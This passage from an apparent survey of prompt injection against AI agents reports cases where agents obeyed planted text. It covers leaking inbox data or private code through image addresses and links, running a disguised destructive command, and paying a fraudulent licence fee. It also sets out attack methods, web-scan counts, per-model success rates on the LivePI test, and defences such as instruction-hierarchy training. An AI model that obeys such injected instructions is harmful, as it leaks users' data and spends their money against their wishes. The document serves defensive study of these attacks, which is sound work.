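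Two more attacks resemble EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to put data from the user's inbox into the address of a web page it opened. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a hidden comment in a pull request led GitHub's Copilot Chat to leak private code through images in its reply.

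| Attack | Fact that made the act wrong | Position that could see it | Guard present | Vendor's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Private data in an image's address | Output | Input and output | Input |
| CamoLeak | Private code leaving through image addresses | Output | Output | Output |
| ShadowLeak | Inbox data in a web request | Action | Not reported | Position not reported |
| Gemini invitations | A question about events set off home devices and other apps | Action | Unclear | Input, action and output |
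| Gemini calendar event | A question about events created one that a stranger could read | Action | Probably all three | Position not reported |
| Anthropic's Slack server | Private data in a posted link | Action | Not reported | None; no longer maintained |
| GitHub issue | Private data in a public pull request | Action | Action (confirmation) | Action, then input |
| Azure DevOps | A request for a review led to a release and published secrets | Action | Not reported | None reported |
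| Claude skill | A command unrelated to the user's task | Action | Input (user's inspection) | None reported |
| WhatsApp, both versions | Chat history or contacts sent to a stranger | Action | Action (confirmation) | None reported |
| Devin | A research task opened the machine's files to the internet | Action | Not reported | None reported |
| Copilot's memory | A request for a summary changed the memory | Action | Not reported | None reported |

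An action-side guard could have checked the deciding fact in 10 of the 12 cases, and an output-side guard in the other two. An input-side guard could not have checked it in any of them, because it always involved the user's request or private data, but it could have detected warning signs. CamoLeak, the Azure DevOps attack and the Claude skill all used text that people could not see, and one WhatsApp attack replaced a tool description that the user had already approved. These signs are weaker evidence than the deciding fact, since hidden comments, for example, are an official GitHub feature with ordinary uses.

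The third column is a judgement made in hindsight, and nobody has tested these hypothetical guards against the attacks. It is also biased toward action-side guards because most published attacks end in a tool call. A guard in the right place can still fail. The confirmation dialogs in the GitHub and WhatsApp cases were action-side guards, but they relied on the user's attention.

For the GitHub case, Invariant Labs proposed a stricter rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. The rule compares each call with the earlier ones, without interpreting the issue's text. It would have blocked the agent's move from the public repository to the private ones. It would also stop a developer from using the agent to copy a fix from one project to another in the same session.

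Where a guard belongs also depends on which machine makes the request. EchoLeak's request came from the employee's browser, so a browser policy could have stopped it. ShadowLeak's came from the provider's servers, where the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have detected it, so the only well-placed guard was a check on the agent's own web requests.

The table omits the Claude for Chrome attack because a guard at any of the three positions would lack the information needed to detect it. Another extension forged the user's click, so Claude's actions matched what looked like a real request. Asking the user to confirm the request before Claude acted could have exposed the forgery.

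### Why the text alone is not enough

Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate order if the user told the agent to do what the document says, but only text to summarize if the user asked for a summary.

An input-side guard that reads only the document returns the same verdict for both users. If it removes the sentence, the second user's task fails. If it lets the sentence through, the first user has to rely on the model to treat it as content. A better classifier cannot fix this because its input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

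Knowing the source helps in some cases. An email asking for details of a planned stock-market listing may be routine if it comes from a colleague but an attack if it comes from a stranger. But the source and form of a sentence may not be enough, as one of the six real attacks that Chang and colleagues analyse shows. A user asked Anthropic's computer-use agent to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, one of which was a destructive command. Claude refused the command in plain form but ran a disguised version. Because the user had asked the agent to follow the PDF's instructions, the presence of instructions was not suspicious, but the effect of that command was.

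That case also shows a limit of action-side guards. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads while working. The paper writes the action as aₜ = π(q, Cₜ), where q is the user's request, Cₜ is the material the agent has read and π is how the agent chooses its action. An attack succeeds if altering that material leads the agent to take an action that is not equivalent, for the task, to the one it would otherwise have taken.

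The action-side guard's advantage in the table is largest when the harmful act has little to do with the user's request, q. If the user asks for a summary, q alone is enough to rule out sending a login code. But if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, q doesn't contain the account number, so the agent has to take it from the invoice. A payment to the attacker's account may then look exactly like the call the user wanted, and the guard needs an independent source for the account number, such as a list of known suppliers.

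*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) extends the argument to all fixed rules. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Banning an action will block its legitimate uses, while allowing it can let in an attacker who makes the setting look appropriate. A ban on copying private code into public repositories would have stopped the GitHub leak, but would also stop a developer from publishing a finished project.

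Fixed rules can still help. A company may accept losing some legitimate uses to close a dangerous route, especially if its employees rarely need those uses. The argument only rules out a fixed rule that blocks every attack and no legitimate work, and most security measures fall far short of that standard.

### Properties that decide where a guard can work

Chang and colleagues classify an injection together with the user's task and the targeted system, using nine dimensions with two categories each. They kept a dimension only if it captures something the others do not and changing its category changes which guards can work, what information they need or what assumptions they rely on. Four of the dimensions are particularly useful for deciding where to put a guard.

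The system's own policy labels each source as trusted or untrusted. If a source is untrusted, information-flow control can limit what its text makes the agent do, even if no guard recognises the text as an attack. These limits would not have stopped the Claude skill, because it counted as trusted, but an action-side guard could still have flagged a command unrelated to secure programming. Labelling every source as untrusted would not fully solve the problem, because the agent may need information from an untrusted source to do its job.

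An attacker can split an attack across several pieces of text. In the Devin attack, one web page led the agent to serve its files locally and another led it to make them public. A filter that checks each page separately can miss the combined effect. A guard that checks the agent's actions can detect it when the agent proposes to open the server to the internet, provided the guard has a record of which files the server offers.

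Which guard could have stopped an exploit depends partly on whether the agent's memory changes. Information-flow control can restrict an untrusted document while the agent is reading it, but not an instruction the agent saves from it and later treats as trusted. Chang and colleagues do not count this as a flaw in information-flow control. A system with memory also needs a guard on what the agent saves and how it later uses it. If the guard checks only the later action, it may be too late to find out who wrote the instruction.

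Some attacks add, remove, replace or reorder the agent's actions, such as by making it pay an invoice that the user only wanted summarized. A guard that compares tool calls with a plan can catch the unexpected payment. Other attacks change only the contents of the actions, such as by making the agent report a $500 invoice as $50. A check on tool names and their order would miss that change, as well as an expected payment that goes to the wrong account.

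These two kinds of effect can be hard to tell apart. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker asks it to send as much money as possible to another account. The human annotators recorded a change in tool choice. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of four models tested as annotators, recorded a change in content because the user had already authorised a payment. Chang and colleagues suggest that finding the largest possible amount may require an extra balance check. Whether a plan-based guard would detect the attack could therefore depend on how the work is divided among the bank's tools.

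The other five dimensions are whether people can see the injected text, whether they can understand it without decoding, whether it takes effect only under a stated condition, whether it concerns the user's topic, and whether it leaves the user's task intact. An attack that changes only content and lets the user's task succeed can be especially hard for a guard to catch, because it passes both a check on the sequence of actions and a check that the task was completed.

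### Six real attacks and nine benchmarks

Chang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to six published attacks: the GitHub issue, the Claude skill, Devin, Copilot's memory, the PDF with setup instructions, and a spreadsheet attack on a command-line assistant. In the spreadsheet attack, a user asked about one customer, and the assistant's reply contained data from other rows. While displaying the reply, macOS Terminal acted on part of it and sent the data out in a network request. The model had only written text, so a guard on tool calls would have had nothing to examine. As with EchoLeak, the leak depended on the program that displayed the reply.

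Five of the six attacks came from untrusted sources, five used a single payload and five left the agent's memory unchanged. Four steered the choice of tools. The spreadsheet and memory attacks counted as changes to content only, the latter because the taxonomy treats a memory write separately from the choice of tools. The six cases were deliberately varied, so these counts don't show how common each property is.

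The researchers then classified nine benchmarks. Most focus on attacks that people can see and understand, use one payload, act unconditionally and don't involve memory. Of the six real attacks, only the GitHub attack has all five properties. Some benchmarks cover the less common properties, but researchers built them mainly to study one such property, such as multiple payloads in StepJack and memory in Trojan Hippo.

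A benchmark's size is a poor guide to its variety. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attack texts but only four scenarios. The version of AgentDojo that Chang and colleagues used has 949 cases, and 560 of them are in the Workspace suite, so the newer version's extra cases are all in that suite. AgentDojo does not specify whether an injection's source is trusted, which makes it hard to use for testing guards that rely on that distinction.

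To measure coverage, the researchers looked at every pair of dimensions. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of categories:

36 × 4 = 144

Nineteen of the 144 combinations (13.2%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of these gaps join two of the less common categories, where 15 of 36 combinations (41.7%) are missing. A combination counts as covered if any one benchmark includes it, so a guard tested on only one or two benchmarks would leave more combinations untested.

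A small experiment suggests that such gaps can matter. Chang and colleagues took 40 Workspace cases in which GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added guard, resisted every attack. Another model then rewrote the cases so that each attack had a condition, concerned the user's topic and changed only content. The rewritten attacks succeeded in seven of the 40 cases (17.5%). The rewriting could also change the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the three properties. It does show that a model can resist every attack in a familiar set of cases and still be vulnerable to others.

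### Repairs as evidence of the cause

The table offers little support for a general rule that the position of a vendor's repair shows what caused the attack, because that position is known for only four of the 12 attacks, and the four differ. CamoLeak led to a repair on the output side, EchoLeak to changes on the input side, the GitHub issue to changes on the action side and then the input side, and the Gemini invitations to changes at all three positions.

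People also mean different things by the cause of an exploit. Cai and colleagues look for the function call that first let the malicious text into the application, so the cause they find is always on the path in. Microsoft (2025) treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend. By that definition, closing the path out can fully repair the vulnerability even if the model still follows the attacker's text.

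Microsoft designs its systems to prevent harm even when some injections succeed, because no one can yet reliably detect every injection. It prefers deterministic guards, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, to probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. Blocking an image request can be deterministic, but recognising a malicious email currently cannot, so a vendor may repair the path out because it can guarantee the result there.

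CamoLeak fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that GitHub changed what was quickest to change. The attack got past GitHub's browser policy and its image service, which accepted only signed addresses, and GitHub then switched off images in Copilot Chat altogether. Legit Security had also shown that the hidden comment could make Copilot recommend a malicious package or offer a link that leaked data when clicked, and switching off images does not by itself prevent either.

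An earlier repair also targeted images. Willison reported in *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) that GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor from loading images from untrusted sites. He listed five other products with the same kind of leak, including ChatGPT and Google Bard. The recurrence suggests that display features should have their own guards, but it is also consistent with vendors blocking individual leak paths without fixing the underlying weakness.

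The timing is consistent with exits being quicker to close. GitHub fixed CamoLeak about two months after its discovery, while Microsoft took about four months to finish fixing EchoLeak, and Google took about as long with the Gemini invitations. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the products and the work involved differ.

EchoLeak shows that vendors don't always limit their repairs to the path out. The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe are on the path in, and limit what Copilot takes from outside messages. Yet in their chart of possible defences, they favour the path out. They predict that strict limits on web addresses and images would stop the final leak and that labelling outside text would not. They ran no experiments, and their predictions are not fully consistent. They write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about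 internal projects, but in the chart they mark a similar restriction as failing against the final leak. They also predict in the chart that an image service with signed addresses would work, but CamoLeak got past a service of that general kind.

GitHub's first change to its tool server, the credential scan of August 2025, was a guard on the action side, and GitHub warned that it would not stop leaks of other data. Its later changes filter what the agent reads. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. That would not have stopped the original attack, whose instructions were visible. GitHub also added an optional lockdown mode, which limits what the agent reads in public repositories to content from people with permission to change the code.

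Lockdown mode would probably have kept the attacker's issue away from the agent. But public issues exist partly so that strangers can report problems, and an agent in lockdown mode cannot help with those reports. The mode also depends on correct labels. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* lists a 2026 flaw in which a shared server used the first user's credentials to check every user's permissions.

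Vendors sometimes decline to fix an exploit because they consider someone else responsible for preventing it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports an attack through the names of files in a project. The vendor declined to issue a fix because VS Code already asks users whether they trust a project's folder. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the vendor treats the folder as a trusted source once the user accepts it. Tenable considers the behaviour a vulnerability, so it and the vendor disagree about whether the user's decision to trust the folder should count as the guard.

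## Counts of injected instructions on the web and in live traffic

Researchers can also study injection by searching for instructions that people have already left where agents might read them. Unlike a list of successful demonstrations, such a search can show how common these instructions are and what their writers want. Public web pages are the easiest to search because archives hold billions of them. Mail and other private traffic are mostly visible only to the companies that carry or filter them.

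### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Two reviewers sorted the matches into real instructions and harmless mentions, using the surrounding text and, where necessary, the page itself. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, to find pages that Common Crawl misses.

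Three searches found 15,387 confirmed instances of injected instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the other two searches returned only matches. Common Crawl contained 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular sites.

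The 15,387 instructions were probably written by far fewer people. The team grouped them into 363 templates that differ only in details such as a name or number, and 54 templates account for 95% of all instances. The most common one, with 3,504 instances, tells the model to return random numbers. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and nearly always on only one page per host. This seems more likely to come from one operator or a shared server setting than from separate decisions by each site. Several other common templates each fill hundreds of pages on a single site.

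Site operators had placed 81% of the injection instances in the Common Crawl data. People with listings on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, had placed 18%, and users who left comments or posts had placed under 2%. The instructions also tend to stay up. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

### What the instructions ask for

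The researchers labelled each instance by its apparent purpose, and some have more than one.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
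| Obtain secrets or the model's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of these 15,387 instances attempt data theft, which was the result in 20 of the 36 attacks on Brodt and colleagues' list. Another 157 contain commands that would damage a system, for example by deleting its files. Most of the rest are aimed at the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and seem to come from site owners who resent those programs.

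The difference is unsurprising because security researchers choose attacks that demonstrate serious harm, while a site owner who wants to annoy a scraper needs only a line of text. A thief who wants one company's data also has little reason to leave instructions on a public page and wait for the right agent to visit, since emailing an employee is more direct.

### What reaches the model after conversion

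About 70% of the instances were in places that a browser does not display. Slightly more than half of all instances, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. Another 2,892 were in code comments, metadata, or structured data meant for search engines. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the team loaded the pages a few months later, 2,939 of these were still there, and styling hid all but 236 of them from human readers.

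A hidden instruction reaches the model only if the program that fetches the page passes it on. These programs often shorten or simplify the page first. Many would discard the headers, and then half of the counted instances could not affect the agent.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on four page formats. They chose 100 distinct injections at random, gave each model the page containing each injection in all four formats, and asked for a summary. A person checked all 5,200 answers. "Plain text" is the page without its HTML markup, and "HTML" keeps the markup. "Raw response" is everything the server sent, including headers, and "snapshot" is a structured outline of the page as a browser renders it.

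| Page format | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, accounted for 50 of the 81. On plain text, they complied with 8% of injections, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups of models. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

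The researchers explain the differences between formats by noting that markup contains evidence that a piece of text is hidden. Stripping the markup removes that evidence but leaves the text, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. Errors account for a small part of the low rate for HTML and raw responses, because long pages exceeded what some models could read. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. The snapshot is the cleaner comparison because it rarely caused errors, and its rate was equally low.

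The conversion step therefore acts as an input-side guard. A plain-text converter usually removes headers and comments, along with any instructions in them, but it can keep text that styling had hidden and present it as ordinary content. A converter that first rendered the page and then dropped whatever a person could not see would remove most of the instructions in this collection without analyzing their meaning. Khodayari and colleagues did not test that design. It would remove some legitimate text, such as descriptions written for screen readers and the contents of closed menus, and it would not remove instructions in plain view.

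The models had no tools, so the compliance rates show whether an injection changed a summary, not whether an agent would have acted on it. Almost all of the injections were also crude, with 99% simply ordering the model to abandon its task. The sample includes each distinct text once, no matter how many pages it appears on, so the 3.9% is not the chance that a randomly chosen injected page will succeed.

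### Google's scan and the false alarms

Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, reports a scan of Common Crawl. Google searched for known phrases to find candidate pages, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of the suspicious text and judge whether it belonged in the document. People then reviewed the results.

The second step was necessary because most of the pages that contain these phrases are research papers, security articles and teaching material that quote prompt injection attacks to explain them. Khodayari's team had the same problem. About 70% of their Common Crawl matches were false alarms, not counting matches in headers, which they accepted without individual review.

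A guard that looks for phrases would make the same mistakes, though how much they matter depends on the agent's work. Khodayari's phrases matched only about one page in 59,000, so an agent that books travel would seldom trigger a false alarm, but one that helps a security analyst read about new attacks would trigger them constantly. Checking whether the text fits the rest of the document, as Gemini did, is more useful than matching phrases, and an input-side guard can do it without knowing the user's request.

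Google sorted most of what remained into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft and destruction. Some deterrents went beyond a request to leave, including one that sent agents to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and its example was a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques researchers published in 2025. It also doubted that the destructive commands would work.

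Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be a dozen pages or several thousand. A single template can fill hundreds of pages on one site, so a few new authors could have caused the increase. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

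### What security companies have found

Several companies that sell protection against prompt injection have published their own findings. Their reports describe individual sites in more detail than the large scans do, but seldom include the number of pages searched.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a page that advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 considers this the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. The report's other 12 cases include pages with instructions for agents to donate money, buy running shoes or send someone $5,000.

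Unit 42's mix of injections differs from the one in Khodayari's academic count. In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of injections were meant to destroy data, whereas destructive commands make up about 1% of Khodayari's. Unit 42 found that 37.8% were delivered as visible text, but only 236 of Khodayari's 15,387 instances were visible on a loaded page. Unit 42 draws on its own monitoring data and publishes percentages without a total, so it is hard to tell whether the web changed or the two teams looked in different places. If Unit 42's visible-text figure is closer to what agents encounter, a converter that removes hidden text would miss more than a third of injections.

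Forcepoint followed in April with Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live sites that the company found with four search phrases. One is the $5,000 site from Unit 42's list, so the companies' cases cannot be added together. Sewani takes the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs of a serious attempt at fraud, though a prank could be just as specific.

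Forcepoint's report also uses "attack" more broadly than the academic one does. On one of the ten sites, hidden text says the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page. Sewani classifies this as a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that stops a system from working. Khodayari and colleagues would probably classify it as content protection, which they consider defensive. Under either label, the agent fails to do what its user asked.

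Sewani also thinks that templates shared across sites suggest organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari's team found much more template sharing but no evidence of coordination, and site owners may be copying amusing lines from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

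By July there was better evidence of coordination. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) traces a group of fraudulent sites to ten code repositories under one GitHub account. Unit 42 had listed one of the sites, the running-shoe page, as a separate case in March. Another site posed as documentation for a Python package. An agent looking for help with the package would read that it needed a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency, to fix an error. Human visitors saw the same payment options.

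This injection fits the task the agent is already doing, unlike the blunt orders in most of Khodayari's collection. Zscaler tested it on an agent with browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid when running on four of 26 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A spending cap would probably have let a $3 payment through. Asking the user to approve each new payee would at least have given them a chance to stop it.

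Zscaler's second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with hidden text that described the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as official when their input included the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

Zscaler's results come from a sandbox, although the company describes them as "measurable real-world impact". It reports no agent that paid outside the sandbox. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, so they may come from earlier frauds.

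### Mail and live traffic

EchoLeak and several other demonstrations delivered injections by email, but in practice attackers seem to use injected mail mostly against AI-based email filters rather than agents. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, finds that the most common injections try to convince a filter that a malicious message is harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that almost all of the injections the company sees in the wild are of this kind, and describes one used in a campaign to steal passwords. The company says attacks on agents that manage a mailbox are mostly proofs of concept, and expects few of them until more people use such agents.

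A company that runs such a filter is well placed to notice attacks on filters, so its figures may overstate their share. But on the ad-review page, too, a fraudster is trying to get past a model meant to catch fraud. An input-side guard that is a language model also reads the attacker's text, so it becomes another target.

In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious prompts in live traffic rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed. Check Point sells AI security products and gives no number of prompts or customers with this result. The company interprets the rise as a sign of more indirect injection, because documents and web pages tend to carry longer attacks than people type.

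Length is weak evidence of origin, however, because people can paste long attacks into a chat themselves. A rise in detections can also come from new customers or a better detector. The figure of nearly 1% is compatible with the one page in 124,000 on the public web. Check Point counts prompts sent to AI systems, where someone may be attacking deliberately and repeatedly, while Common Crawl mostly contains pages not written to attack AI systems.

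An earlier Check Point study found that early attacks on agents concentrated on extracting internal instructions, getting around safety controls and exploiting connected tools, according to SecurityBrief's *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (2026). But Rojas-Carulla explains in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* that the study combined data from live customer systems with data from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people attack agents for practice. Players attack whatever the game sets them, so the combined data provides little evidence of what criminals want.

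### Places the counts do not cover

These counts largely omit social media. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, and Google has left social media for a separate study. Skipping sites that disallow crawlers may also exclude some of the publishers most hostile to AI scrapers, who have more reason than most to plant instructions. Code repositories have no comparable count, although some of the most serious demonstrations delivered instructions through issues and pull requests. Zscaler found its ten repositories by following one campaign, not by searching GitHub.

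A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give every other visitor a harmless page, which is the version Common Crawl would store. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason, and because a phrase search misses disguised wording, most languages other than English, and text inside images. The search also misses attacks that contain no instructions.

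## Experiments that compare the paths in

The web counts show how often people leave instructions where agents might read them, but not which path gives an attacker the best chance of success. An experiment can compare paths by giving the attacker the same goals on each one. The effect of the path is hard to isolate, because changing the path usually also changes the wording of the attack, the user's request and the label that the agent's program puts on the text.

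### Seven paths into one live agent

Zhao and colleagues designed LivePI to compare these paths on a working agent. They ran OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a web browser, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They also created an imaginary user's files, including a bank statement and a wallet key, and restored them before each run. The attacker had five goals: email out files about cryptocurrency, switch off the server's firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency.

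Three of the seven paths are group chats, one on each messaging service. The others are email, a to-do list on the server's disk, a programming tutorial on Gist (GitHub's service for sharing short texts) and a public code repository. Seven paths, 12 attack techniques and five goals could make 420 combinations, but many are not feasible, and LivePI uses 169:

(3 × 1 × 5) + (3 × 10 × 5) + 4 = 169

In the group chats, the attacker makes one plain request for each goal. In email, the to-do list and the tutorial, the attacker uses the same ten techniques. The repository contains malicious code for four of the goals. The table gives attack success rates, and its final column pools the results for the five models.

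| Path in | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| To-do list | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% | 25.2% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% | 9.2% |
| Gist tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 4.0% |
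| Total | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% | 22.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the to-do list, email and the tutorial, because the attacks have the same goals and techniques and OpenClaw labels all three sources as tool results. Attacks through the to-do list succeeded about six times as often as those through the tutorial. The user's request may explain part of the gap. The user asks the agent to complete the items on the list in order, so an extra item looks like part of the job, much like the destructive command in the PDF of setup instructions. The user also asks the agent to follow the tutorial's steps, but an order to move money or forward mail may stand out more in a guide to a programming language.

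The repository cases measure something different. The malicious code runs when the agent installs or imports the package, so the result shows whether an agent will run a stranger's code, not whether it will obey a stranger's instructions. Four cases are also very few. If all n attempts succeed, the lower end of the usual 95% (Wilson) interval for the true rate is

n / (n + 1.96²)

For n = 4 that is about 51%, and for the 15 group-chat cases it is about 80%. The published rates have no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so chance could also explain some of the smaller differences between models.

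The researchers used GPT-5.3 to judge whether each attack had succeeded, which could bias the results for GPT-5.3-Codex, a tested model from the same family. For goals with a concrete effect, they also checked outgoing mail, transaction records and security settings, which makes such bias less of a concern.

### Why group chat always worked

The likely cause is that OpenClaw gives group-chat messages the same "user" role as its owner's requests. The program can identify its owner, and it separately restricts some tools to the owner, but the role label the model receives doesn't distinguish the owner's messages from other people's.

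Zhao and colleagues call this difference in roles "one principal proximate cause" of the result, and their evidence supports little more than that. The chat attacks also differ from the others because they are worded as plain requests and because the stranger's message starts the agent's work instead of interrupting a task from the owner. Sending the same chat messages under the tool role would better isolate the effect of the role, but LivePI has no such condition. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. A coding agent refused a request in a tool result but carried out the same request when the software presented it as a user message.

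*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a less controlled setting. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, full command-line access and a shared Discord chat. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, both also in LivePI. Some agents complied with people who were not their owners.

The obvious fix is to label text by its author instead of its channel. Messages from the owner's account would keep the user role, and messages from anyone else in the chat would get a lower one. Chat services make this fairly easy because each message comes with an account identifier. A display name is not enough, since anyone can copy it, and in one case in *Agents of Chaos* someone impersonated an agent's owner.

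Author labels also have problems. If the owner pastes a stranger's text into the chat, the program will label it as the owner's. If the agent copies a stranger's text into its memory or passes it to another agent, the program has to keep the original label, or the agent will trust the text more each time it moves. If the agent serves a whole group, "not the owner" is too crude a label, and the program needs rules for what other members may ask for, such as allowing questions but not payments.

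### Training models to rank instructions

A correct label helps only if the model respects it. OpenAI researchers proposed training models to do so in 2024, under the name "instruction hierarchy". Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a recent version from the same company. It ranks four roles in the order given earlier, from system down to tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. The model should work down the ranking as follows:

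Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that leaves at least one response
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule would not protect the mailbox in the earlier example. The user asked for a summary, and the agent can write one and also forward the login code without disobeying the user. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this by giving instructions in tool results no authority by default, so the model should treat the stranger's request as information whether or not it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

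In each training exercise, a high-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the trainee model break the rule, then tests and revises it up to a fixed limit. The trainee then answers several times, a short program checks each answer against the rule, and reinforcement learning makes answers that follow the rule more likely. In some exercises the request only looks forbidden, and refusing counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these exercises out, the average score on tests of avoiding needless refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

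The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. Paid human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Performance in ordinary chat fell modestly, with the model's win rate against an older model dropping from 71% to 66%. The 100% score came from a fixed set of attacks, and when the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate kept climbing.

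Other work suggests that this training can carry over from one kind of conflict to another. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to reason about conflicts between system and user instructions. The success rate of jailbreaks and prompt injections fell by up to 20 percentage points, although the training examples did not include tool results.

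LivePI gives some idea of how well current models have learned the ranking. In the 150 cases that arrived as tool results, Claude Opus 4.6 failed once, Kimi K2.5 nine times, GPT-5.3-Codex 27 times, GLM-5 28 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31 times. All five failed every time in group chat, which accounted for 15 of Claude's 18 failures across the benchmark. One would expect these results if training had taught the models, to varying degrees, to distrust tool results, but the program had put strangers' group chat messages under a trusted label.

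Better training would not fix that mistake and could make it worse. Guo and colleagues instruct a monitoring model that the later of two instructions with equal authority wins. Under that rule, a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would obey a stranger over the owner if the stranger wrote in the chat later.

The models must be responding to more than the role label, though. GPT-5.3-Codex followed 34% of the attacks in the to-do list and none in the tutorial, although both carried the same label. Models may be judging whether an instruction fits the task, or they may be recognising familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspected when they studied role confusion. LivePI cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some tests of the hierarchy are further from real use. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test set, IHEval, supplies both the tool calls and their results ready-made,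 so the model never chooses a tool itself.

More detailed author labels would also require more training. With k levels, a model has to learn k(k − 1)/2 pairwise rankings, so OpenAI's four roles require six. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and tests all ten pairs.

### Direct and indirect attacks in the 2025 challenge

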